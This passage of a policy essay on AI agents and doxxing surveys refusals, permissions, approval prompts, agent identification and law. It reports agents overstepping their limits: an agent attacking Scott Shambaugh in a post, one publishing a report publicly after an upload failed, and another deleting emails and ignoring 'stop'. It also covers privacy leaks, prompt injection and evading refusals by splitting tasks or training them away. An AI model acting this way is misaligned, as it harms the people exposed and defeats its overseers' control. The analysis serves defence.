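A provider could close the gap between chat and agents and still miss much of the abuse, partly because people can divide a harmful job into parts that look harmless. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same interviews, in which a researcher named Li got around a model's safeguards this way and identified six of 24 scientists. A model that refused these parts would also have refused honest researchers who asked for the same tasks.

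Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 people (27%) without dividing the task, and the study that divided it had a 25% success rate. The two studies used different agents, so this isn't a clean comparison, but dividing the task seems to have been unnecessary in this case. Dividing it will become more useful if providers train their models to refuse the direct request more often.

Account monitoring can link the parts of a task if they all come from one account, but not if the user spreads them over several providers, because each provider sees only its own share. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh switched between providers in this way. Companies could warn each other about suspicious accounts, but for searches about people, this would mean sharing records of whom their customers had looked up, and most of those customers would have done nothing wrong.

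Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid all of these controls. The developer can train such a model to refuse, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B refused about nine in ten AgentHarm tasks. But a user can train the refusals away, as Padhi and colleagues did with a smaller Llama, and can run the model without a classifier or an account. Misuse doesn't require the best available model, and some open models were among the most successful in Wen and Li's test on synthetic interviews.

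Refusals are therefore weakest against people who are skilled, patient or part of a group that shares tools, like the users of Soyjak Party. They may work better against someone who is angry late at night and has only an ordinary assistant on their phone. If the assistant declines, that person has to find another tool or do the work alone, and may have calmed down by morning. A refusal restores a little of the tedium that practical obscurity has always depended on, though nobody seems to have measured how many people give up.

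### The cost of refusing too much

Refusing more requests also turns away people with good reasons. Anthropic put a lot of work into its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but they still blocked some harmless uses. Requests to look someone up are probably harder to sort, because a request to attack a computer network often contains technical signs of its purpose, while a request for an address may contain only a name.

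Overcautious models would also turn away people who want to check what a stalker could find about them. A provider could confirm that a woman is asking about herself, but she would have to give it an identity document when she most wants to stay hidden.

Another approach, modelled on the verification programmes for Mythos, would let journalists, lawyers and charities that help abuse victims apply for fuller access. This would help some of the people whom refusals hurt most, but it would leave out freelance journalists, people looking for lost relatives and victims with no organisation behind them. A credential also doesn't prove good intentions, since a police officer or private investigator can stalk a former partner.

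Such a scheme would leave the ability to profile people mostly with institutions. Paleka and colleagues warn that unless the law restrains them, governments and others who use AI will gain "unprecedented power" over what people can say and keep private. A government that can run its own models doesn't need a provider's permission. If providers refuse everybody else, an official could still profile his critics, while a reporter investigating him could not use the same tool. Refusals should therefore be narrow and aimed at information that would let someone show up at a private person's home.

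### Testing profiling ability before release

Paleka and colleagues propose pre-release tests that would measure both what a model can find out about people and what it declines to look for. The two can differ greatly. When GPT-4o didn't refuse a task in AgentHarm, it scored 90.1% on the harmful tasks and 89.9% on the harmless ones, so anyone who got past its refusals would have had its full ability.

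Measured ability already affects the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 much weaker at cyberattacks than Mythos 5, and gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A provider could also base its safeguards against profiling on how well a model does it. It might put few restrictions on a model that finds little beyond a person's employer, and add classifiers and closer monitoring to one that can work out a home address from scattered clues.

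The test would mostly follow the design of the comparison between the agent and the private investigators. Volunteers would answer intrusive questions about themselves, and each new model would try to find those answers on the web. The provider would run the test once with the model's safeguards and once without, then report the share of correct answers and the cost of each.

One run would cost about $2,200 with the larger budget of $70 per person. If the true score is near 50%, a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 385 independent answers, or 31 volunteers at roughly 12.6 questions each. A careful provider would recruit more people, since answers about the same person aren't independent, but the cost would still be trivial compared with that of training a model.

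The volunteers would have to be real people, because an invented person leaves no traces on the web. They would also have to vary, because every model would look dangerous if they were all academics and safe if they all rarely went online. The provider would need to keep the answers secret and replace some volunteers from time to time, as new pages about them appear and later models learn from those pages.

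A more basic objection is that profiling isn't a separate skill. A model that can trace a company's hidden owner can also trace a person, so a developer can't remove one ability without damaging the other. This is a good reason not to use the test to decide what a model should be able to do, but the result could still help a provider decide how to release it. If a model can find a stranger's address for $2, the provider should limit how many people one account can look up, even if no single search is suspicious.

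The test matters most for open-weight models, though their developers may have the least reason to run it. A company that serves its own model can discover a problem after release and add a classifier the following week, but a developer that has published a model's parameters can't add one to the copies other people run.

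## Limiting what an agent may do

A refusal depends on the model's judgement, which can fail. Other safeguards are built into the software that runs the model's tool calls, so they still hold when the model misjudges a situation. Whoever sets up that software can leave out a tool, withhold a password or require a person to approve a call.

### Access and accounts

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The software checks each call the agent makes against a list of permitted tools, files and accounts, and blocks any call that isn't covered. An agent that plans marathon training for Tom Reed, the invented nurse, needs access to his calendar but not his email.

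With a read-only default, an agent starts with tools that only fetch information, and its owner has to add each tool that can post or send. This is easy to enforce because the software doesn't need to understand any text. It also protects other people well from having their information published, though the agent can still compile a dossier on them for its owner. But an assistant that can't send anything is of limited use, so most owners will soon add the tools.

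Giving an agent separate accounts keeps it away from its owner's files and stops it from posting under the owner's name. This protected the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, but not Shambaugh himself.

Permissions also do little to limit what an agent uses its access for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had seen agents do more than asked while staying within their permissions. The study adds that agents denied permission look for another way, so blocking one tool may only move the problem. Anthropic saw this internally when an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check stopped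 it.

### Contextual integrity as a check on outgoing data

Lists of permitted tools can't distinguish a harmless message from one that exposes someone. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory, contextual integrity, offers a way to do so. Under this theory, information should flow only in ways allowed by the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Judging a flow requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, the activity it belongs to and the terms on which it is passed along, such as in confidence.

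Suppose Reed tells his ward manager that he is ill. The manager may pass this on to the payroll office, which has to arrange his sick pay, but not to his running club. A filter that blocks a list of secret facts would get one of these cases wrong, because both involve the same fact.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) implemented the theory in software, to guard against outsiders who mislead an agent about the situation it is in. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other party claims that aliens are invading and that the user must reveal their age to save the Earth, and some models gave the age.

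The design uses two models:

U_min = M(t, U)

answer = A(q, t, U_min)

Here t is the user's task, U is all of the user's data and q is the outsider's question. The first model, M, selects the data that the task requires. The second model, A, talks to the outsider and can see only this selection. Since q doesn't appear in the first line, nothing the outsider writes can change what M selects. If A lacks something it needs, it has to request it from the user.

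The researchers tested the design on invented people, whose details included medications, addresses and hobbies. An ordinary agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the inappropriate details when the questions were plain, but only 45% when they were manipulative. The two-model design withheld 97% in both cases, but it answered only 89% of the appropriate plain questions, compared with 99% for the ordinary agent.

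The models are now old, but the design still has the weakness that M needs a precise description of the task. When M had only a broad area, such as scheduling or health, the share of details withheld fell from 97% to 69%. The design also assumes that the data is about the user, who can say what is appropriate and approve exceptions. If the agent belongs to Reed's sister and the data is about Reed, the design has no step for consulting him.

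Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, studied whether agents leak private information during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. They gave agents 246 tasks on private copies of a forum, a shop and a code-sharing site. Each task came with an instruction and a document, such as a chat between colleagues, that mixed useful information with an irrelevant private fact. For example, an agent had to comment on a code change, and the chat also mentioned that a colleague would soon be away. Another model then checked whether the private fact appeared in anything the agent typed.

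Leak rates ranged from 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Privacy instructions with worked examples reduced the rates to between 6% and 18%, while task success fell by two to six percentage points. Most leaks occurred in long texts. At least one model leaked the private fact in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, where a leak would do the most damage, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

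The paper concludes that models look much more careful when asked whether sharing a fact would be acceptable than when they carry out a task. Its comparison seems to contain a mistake, because the figures it gives for privacy during tasks are identical to the task-success scores it reports elsewhere. Using the privacy scores instead, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o mini, which gave the careful answer 89% of the time when asked but kept the fact private in 54% of tasks. It does not hold for either Llama model, as both did better during tasks than when asked.

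Newer models have the same problem when a website encourages them to share information. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a short summary of what they needed for a task, such as returning a purchase, but left out one detail that the form required. The agents could find that detail in records that the user had not authorised them to use. Many opened those records and also took other information from them, which they entered in optional fields that the website had described as helpful.

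Across three kinds of agent software, agents that finished the task disclosed on average 39% of the details researchers had planted about other people, such as relatives and travel companions. These people would never have dealt with the website. Strict written rules about which records to use raised the share of runs that finished without a leak from 10% to 23%, but only about 30% of runs finished at all under those rules.

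A check just before submission worked much better. A separate model received the user's summary and the completed form, and cleared every optional field whose content didn't come from the summary. Disclosure about other people fell from 43.9% to 1.4%, and the agents finished as many tasks as before.

This check always lets required fields through, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put an unauthorised detail in one of them. That is a serious gap for doxxing, because the text of a social media post is a required field, and the software would have to hold back the whole post to keep the detail out. The check also compares the form with what the user supplied, so it lets a stranger's address through if the user supplied it.

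Even a check that covered every private fact in the agent's files could miss some exposures. Ko and colleagues argue that privacy tests should also measure which identities an agent can infer, since a name it works out from several harmless clues may not appear in any of the files.

### Keeping private data away from strangers' instructions

Prompt injection works because a model can't reliably tell its owner's instructions from those in a web page. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Each is fairly safe on its own.

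Suppose Reed's sister has an agent that can read her old emails, read new messages from anyone, and write to anyone. A stalker sends her an email with a hidden instruction to find Reed's new address and forward it. Restricting any one of these abilities can stop the attack, even if the model doesn't recognise the trick. If the agent can't read her old emails, it has no address to send. If it reads only messages from people she knows, it never receives the instruction, unless the stalker has taken over a friend's account. If it can write only to existing contacts, the address doesn't reach the stalker.

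Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check. C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers actions such as deleting files.

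Both rules date from 2025, and models have since become harder to hijack. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newer models with their safeguards on, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode. But zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and an attacker can send the same email to thousands of agents. So Willison's argument for separation still holds, though separation is less urgent for the best models.

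The rules protect the owner's data, however, so they are a poor defence against doxxing by the owner's own agent. Meta's rule permits an agent that reads the open web and can post, because it has A and C but not B. Those two abilities are enough to research a stranger and publish the result. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had roughly this setup. Meta itself says the rule is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes or spam.

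### Approving 200 actions, or only a few

The most direct way to protect other people is to have a person approve each message before it goes out. The software can pause the tool call that would send the message, show it to the owner, and run it only if the owner agrees. With a draft queue, the agent stores each message and keeps working, and the owner reads and approves the drafts later. Both methods fail if the owner approves messages without reading them, or if the agent has another way to send them.

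Owners often approve an agent's actions without reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

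The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative. Neither fact easily explains the decline over a session.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which 20 send or publish something, and five of those 20 are about another person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who approved 18 actions one at a time spent 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. The table combines these figures with Anthropic's rates.

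| | All 200 actions | The 20 that send or publish | The 5 about another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time per day** | 26 minutes | Under 3 minutes | 40 seconds |
| **Chance of catching one harmful message** | About 8% | About 17% | About 17% |
| **What the software must recognise** | Nothing | Which tools send or publish | Whom a text is about |

The 8% figure is based on the assumptions that the harmful message is equally likely to come at any point in the day, and that the owner catches 17% of such messages in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Approving everything therefore takes the owner much more time and makes them less likely to catch the harmful message.

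Requiring approval for all 20 outgoing messages seems better than trying to pick out the five. It takes about two more minutes, and the software only has to identify which tools can send messages. A model that sorts messages by subject will miss some. Yan's classifier, which sorted tools by what they do, let through 14% of the tools that a rule was supposed to block.

A 17% chance is still poor, but people probably read a public post more carefully than a line of code. In Yan's study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. At one point, it tried to announce publicly that the user was travelling. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action separately, 27 refused this one. They saw a plain-language description, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command.

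The same study suggests that reducing the number of prompts may have limited benefits. Another group set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11. Of the 31 people in this group who were asked about the travel post, only 16 refused it. The comparison is imperfect because people saw this prompt only if they had chosen "ask" for such actions, and Yan recruited part of the group later. Still, the result suggests that people who choose to be asked don't necessarily check more carefully. The post would also have exposed the participants' own details, and nobody has shown that people are as careful with a stranger's.

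Better approval prompts may help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A useful prompt for an outgoing message would show the full text, the recipients, the people named in it and whether the user can retract it.

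### Software that approves on the owner's behalf

Because people are unreliable reviewers, Anthropic now has a second model check the riskier actions of its programming agent. Routine actions, such as reading files, skip this check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the model to a bad decision, and the web pages the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. The model blocks actions such as sending data to a service that the user never mentioned. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

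The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It would presumably make similar mistakes with messages. If Reed's sister writes "sort out the birthday party", the classifier has to decide whether she has agreed to share his address with 30 guests.

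The bigger problem for targets is that the classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, and a stalker who tells an agent to post an address has authorised the post.

### Rate limits, logs and off switches

Rate-limiting software counts how many messages an agent has sent, to whom and how recently, and blocks any beyond a fixed number, regardless of their content. A sensible version would stop an agent from writing again to someone who hasn't replied to its first two messages. This would block a long series of polite reminders, which a text filter would allow.

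Rate limits can't prevent doxxing, because one post is enough. They also fail to stop harassment from many accounts if each account has its own limit. A reader of The Shamblog wrote that she had deleted a social media page because a stalker had targeted her with 300 bots. Her story is unverified, and the bots may have been simple scripts, but a limit of one message a day per bot would still allow 300 messages a day to reach her.

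Logs record what the agent received, what it did and what its owner told it. They don't block any actions, but the owner can use them to notice a problem and find out whom it affected. The owner has to keep the log where the agent can't edit it. The log will contain private information the agent handled, which can leak again if the owner is careless with it.

An off switch has to work from outside the model, because the model receives "stop" as more text and may not act on it. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had instructed an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting emails from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. An effective switch ends the program, cancels its scheduled jobs and revokes its passwords.

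Switching an agent off doesn't undo what it has learned or sent. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto as saying there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen. For example, if users stop OpenAI's dots from sharing memory with ChatGPT, the information the dots have already received isn't deleted automatically.

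### Which measures would have helped Shambaugh and Robb

The table applies these measures to the post about Shambaugh and to Muse's sharing of Matt Robb's address with a buyer.

| Measure | Attack on Shambaugh | Robb's address |
|---|---|---|
| **Least privilege and separate accounts** | The operator had separate accounts, which didn't help | Would have worked if Muse had needed to request the address |
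| **Read-only default** | Would have prevented the post | Would have prevented the message, but also the sale |
| **Check on outgoing data** | Probably no help, since the post used public and invented facts | Would have worked only if it tested whether Robb expected a visitor |
| **Defences against prompt injection** | No help, as far as anyone knows | No help |
| **Approval or draft queue** | Would have worked if the operator had read the post and objected | Would almost certainly have worked |
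| **Rate limit** | No help against a first post | No help against a single message |
| **Logs** | Could have settled who was responsible | Could have alerted Robb if he had checked in time |
| **Off switch** | Could have ended the agent's activity sooner | Too late, since Robb didn't know about the visit |

Only requiring approval had a good chance of stopping both incidents without making the agent useless. It would have worked better for Robb, who had expected Muse to check with him and had an obvious interest in protecting his own address. Shambaugh would have had to rely on a stranger, the agent's operator, who supervised it so little that they might have approved a 1,100-word draft after reading only the title.

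### When the operator doesn't want the limits

All of these measures put the work on the operator, while much of the benefit goes to people the operator may never meet. Even operators who mean no harm remove safeguards that slow them down. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in its programming agent started with permission checks turned off, although those checks mainly protect the users' own work. Operators will probably accept even less inconvenience to protect strangers.

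Good defaults can still help with careless owners. If an agent holds every public post that names a private person until its owner has read it, at least some owners will notice what they are about to publish. A company that runs agents on its own computers could go further and set limits that users can't remove, such as a cap on messages to people who don't reply.

Someone who wants to harass Reed will approve every draft, raise every limit and ignore the log. On a hosted service, the company's fixed limits would still restrict that person. A harasser who runs free agent software and an open-weight model on a private computer controls every safeguard described here, and only the platforms that receive the messages can block them.

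## Tracing agents and holding someone responsible

A platform has to recognise an abusive agent before blocking it, and a target who wants to sue needs to know who runs the agent. A website receives only a series of requests, and the target may see only an email or a post. Several proposals would attach more information to agents or accounts, but most of them need the operator's cooperation. A related difficulty is that the law is usually based on the assumption that a person wrote a statement or at least read it.

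### How a website can recognise an agent

When software requests a web page, it sends a line of text that names the program. Anyone can put any name there, so websites look for better evidence. *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) lists three ways to confirm who operates a bot: the internet's directory of names (DNS), network addresses that the operator has published, and a cryptographic signature.

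Few agents are easy to trace. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found seven that published a stable name and a range of addresses. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, it found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Browser Use's makers advertised that their agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

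A website can also identify an agent by how it behaves, without relying on what it claims to be. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website with small tests, such as a button that appears only when the cursor passes over a panel. An agent that reads the page's code may find the button without moving the cursor there. A simple classifier used mouse movements, the timing of requests and technical details of the connection to tell six agent systems apart from each other, from people and from older crawlers with 100% accuracy.

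That result comes from the researchers' own website, and an operator who knew about such tests could fake the mouse movements. The method also identifies only the software, so if a stalker and a travel agency both use Browser Use, their agents will look much the same.

Someone who receives a hostile email has even less evidence of who or what sent it. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in June 2026 that one of its journalists had tried to fool Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Pangram labelled 504 of the 588 AI-written samples in the final set as human. A message's claim to be automated isn't proof either, because a person could have typed it. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an email from "Kudzu", supposedly an agent on somebody's laptop. The email disputed an article's claim that nobody could know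 whether an agent had acted autonomously, and offered Kudzu as a counterexample.

### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that would let websites recognise an agent reliably. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which is not yet a standard. It works in three steps:

1. The agent's provider creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
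2. With each request, the agent sends that address and a signature made with the private key.
3. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at that address, so the website can recognise the agent on its next visit and limit or block it. The signature does not prove who operates the agent or that it is harmless. An agent can also abandon one address and start again with another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest agents that identify themselves to websites. A missing signature proves nothing, since most requests don't have one.

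A signature may also be weak evidence about a post. By default, it covers the website's name but not the text that the agent sends, so if an agent posted an accusation, the signature would show that it had contacted the website but not what it had written. The agent can add a code computed from the text, but the draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages.

Agents that identify themselves honestly but can't prove it are at a disadvantage. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 10,000 popular websites, once as an ordinary browser and once as ChatGPT's page fetcher, changing only the name they gave. Under ChatGPT's name, they got the same page on 74% of sites, a different page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. When they used Firefox's name, only 0.5% of sites refused. An operator can avoid most of these refusals by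 falsely giving a browser's name. In a smaller test, a genuine Anthropic fetcher, whose address websites could verify, received 77% of the pages that websites had refused to an imitation. Signatures would give other honest agents that advantage, but operators would still have a reason to pose as browsers.

### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent, its user, its developer and the company that runs it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea in more detail in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each ID would belong to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with a model, because two people can use the same model for very different purposes. The ID would contain a unique code and could list earlier incidents or the agent that created the instance.

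In one of their examples, a user's agent creates several others to make scam calls. If the phone company records each calling agent's ID, and that ID includes which agent created the caller, investigators can trace the calls to the first agent and then to its user. They could trace a harassment campaign by ten linked agents the same way.

The system would have to prevent people from inventing IDs or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Otherwise, a harasser could make an innocent operator look guilty. An ID also has to work across platforms. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. A global ID could show Tom Reed, the invented nurse, that one agent was behind the messages on two platforms. But it could also let companies track a harmless person's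 agent from site to site.

Identity binding is the most useful addition for a target who wants to sue. It means checking the legal identity of the person or company behind an agent and linking it to the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to registering a car. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when there is a legal reason to do so.

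An ID system would miss agents that people run on their own computers, because no company is there to issue the IDs. A platform could refuse any agent without an ID, but the 2024 proposal recommends limited trials and continued access for agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on how much they can do. According to the proposal, IDs are most justified where an agent can have a large effect, such as by contacting people.

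### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Platforms can also ask people to prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes a credential that an issuer, such as a government, gives to each person at most once. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms, even if they work together.

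Suppose a forum allows one account per credential. A stalker who wants 300 accounts needs credentials from 299 other people. If the forum accepts five issuers, he can get only five accounts by himself. A ban would also be harder to evade, because the same credential always produces the same pseudonym on that forum.

A personhood credential shows that a person opened the account, but that person can still hand the account to an agent. Adler and colleagues accept this and suggest that people could also use their credential to vouch openly for an agent. A forum could then suspend whoever vouched for an abusive agent without learning their name. A target who wanted to sue would still need the name, which the credential is designed to hide.

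Commercial interest in proof-of-human systems is growing. Dina (2026) reports that the World Foundation raised $52 million in a token sale, which will help expand one of them, World ID, across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign.

| Method | What it proves | Who has to adopt it | What a hostile operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declared name** | Nothing by itself | The operator | Claim to be a browser |
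| **Behavioural tests** | Which software is probably visiting | The website | Change how the software behaves |
| **Signed requests** | That the sender holds a key published at a certain address | Operators and websites | Send unsigned requests or start again with a new address |
| **Agent ID with identity binding** | Which agent acted and who is behind it | Companies that run agents, platforms and whoever keeps the names | Run an agent privately, or borrow or steal an ID |
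| **Personhood credential** | That a person obtained the account | Issuers and platforms | Give the account to an agent or pay people for their credentials |

### New rules on platforms and software projects

In March 2026, Reddit announced new rules under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways were to carry an "[App]" label on their profiles from 31 March (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026). Reddit also said it would ask some accounts to verify that they are human. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote that the aim was "to confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is" (quoted in Slashdot, *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, 2026).

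The label helps readers recognise bots whose operators register them. Someone who runs an agent to harass people won't register it, so only the verification checks and removals affect that person. But a human can pass the check and then let the agent continue.

Open-source projects, including matplotlib, have mostly taken measures against poor contributions rather than harassment. In January 2026, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its cash rewards for security reports after receiving many worthless AI-written ones. The following month, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, which lets a project accept contributions only from people vouched for by someone it trusts. This would keep out most unknown agents, but also talented newcomers who know nobody to vouch for them.

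GitHub's terms have long allowed an automated account only if a human sets it up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does. This gives GitHub a reason to close an account, but it doesn't reveal the human's identity to a target. Scott Shambaugh, whom MJ Rathbun attacked, wrote on The Shamblog that policy was urgently needed on identifying AI, tracing its owners and making operators liable, with platforms required to enforce the rules.

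### The cost to anonymous users

Anything that makes agents easier to trace can do the same for people. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to doxxing. A database that links agents to their operators' legal names would be valuable to a thief, and a government could order the database's owner to hand over the names of critics.

Meunier and Major advise against signing keys that represent individual humans, because websites could use them to track those people. They prefer keys that represent a company or role. This protects users' privacy, but a target who wants to know which person used a company's agent learns only the company's name.

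Platforms could require a traceable identity only from agents that post publicly or message strangers, and exempt human accounts. To enforce this, a platform would have to decide which accounts are automated, and it would sometimes be wrong. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability might fail a test based on mouse movements. A whistleblower who uses a model to disguise their writing style might also be mistaken for an agent.

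Identity binding seems justified for agents that contact strangers, provided that only a court can order the intermediary to release a name. The case for checking everyone's identity is much weaker, because the checks would take some privacy from all pseudonymous users and would still miss a harasser who uses someone else's account.

### Is it unlawful to compile public facts?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it often apply to compiling public information about someone, because information about a person remains personal data even if anyone can look it up. Whoever compiles it needs a legal basis and usually has to inform the person within a month. A stalker is unlikely to do so, and the target may therefore never learn that there is anything to complain about.

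The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities. A man who compiles a dossier on his former wife and shows it to nobody might rely on this exemption, but he couldn't if he posted the dossier publicly, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Lindqvist* (2003) that the exemption doesn't cover a web page that anyone can read.

The EU Court of Justice described something close to a dossier in its 2014 ruling against Google. It reasoned that a search for someone's name gives a structured overview of their life that would otherwise be very difficult to assemble. People can therefore ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The original page can stay online, and the public's interest in the information can outweigh the request, especially if the person has a public role.

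This right gives limited protection against an agent. It applies to searches for the person's name, but an agent can also search for the running club, the hospital ward or the street. If Reed had the club's results removed from searches for "Tom Reed", an agent could still open the club's website and find him there. In 2019, the court also held that EU law doesn't require Google to remove links from its results worldwide.

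American law recognises the harm of aggregation mainly when the government is involved. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a person's compiled criminal record, although the separate entries were public. It cited the "practical obscurity" of such records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of location records from a phone company.

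Neither ruling stops a private person from compiling public facts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets rules for companies that sell reports for decisions about jobs, credit or housing, so it doesn't cover a curious neighbour using an agent. Most state privacy laws regulate businesses and exempt much publicly available information. From August 2026, California's Delete Act requires registered data brokers to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website. The Act doesn't restrict agents, though it removes some of their sources.

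### Is it unlawful to publish them?

Publishing is more often an offence, but the details vary.

| Place | What the law covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | Since 2024, obtaining or spreading someone's identifying details to frighten them, seriously harass them or hinder their work | The prosecution has to prove that purpose |
| **Germany** | Since 2021, spreading personal data in a way that is suited and intended to expose someone to certain crimes | It doesn't cover every embarrassing disclosure |
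| **Australia** | Since late 2024, publishing personal data online in a way that reasonable people would consider menacing or harassing | Careless disclosure may fall outside it |
| **England and Wales** | Harassment, with no separate doxxing offence | Harassment of one person requires conduct on at least two occasions |
| **United States** | Federal stalking law and some state doxxing laws, including civil claims in Illinois and California | Most require intent or recklessness, and the First Amendment limits them all |

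The Dutch law is unusual because it covers obtaining the details. Prosecutors could in principle act against someone who used an agent to compile a dossier for a harassment campaign before anyone posted it. They would need evidence of the purpose, such as the instructions the person gave the agent. Developers of AI doxxing services would be harder to prosecute, since they could say they didn't know what their customers intended.

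These laws work best when someone has directed an agent against a target, and poorly when nobody meant to expose anyone, as when Muse gave out Matt Robb's address. An agent has no intent that a criminal court could consider, and its owner may have had none either. Civil claims do not always require intent. In Europe, a person can seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR without proving malice. Since June 2025, people in Australia have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless.

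### Who answers for a false statement that nobody read?

A target can't sue the agent itself, because it isn't a legal person. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer about fares, and ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the claim.

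A defamation claim often also depends on fault. In the United States, a private person generally has to show that the defendant was at least negligent, and letting an agent publish unchecked posts about real people could well count as negligence. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. Not having read the post could help an operator in such a case, because the operator would have had no view on whether it was true. This defense is weaker for later posts if the operator keeps the agent running after a complaint.

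Under English law, a person who publishes a defamatory statement can be liable even if they were careful, although there are defences for those who only help to distribute it. If someone created a blog and told an agent to fill it, a court would probably treat that person as a publisher, but the situation is new and they could dispute this.

The model's provider has more money than most operators and is easier to find, but a lawsuit against it is harder to win. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because the journalist hadn't believed the statement, the host hadn't shown negligence or any loss, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Readers of a post on a public blog, by contrast, might never have seen the warning.

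According to Indicator, a German regional court held Google liable after its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. The court reasoned that the feature presents results "in its own words and according to its own structure", so Google couldn't treat the summaries as a list of other people's statements.

The court's reasoning would fit Grok's public replies, which xAI's own account posts on X. It fits MJ Rathbun less well, because the operator chose the model, gave it instructions and ran the blog. It fits the developer of an open-weight model least, because the developer may not know that the agent exists. The decision also came from a regional court, so other German courts don't have to follow it.

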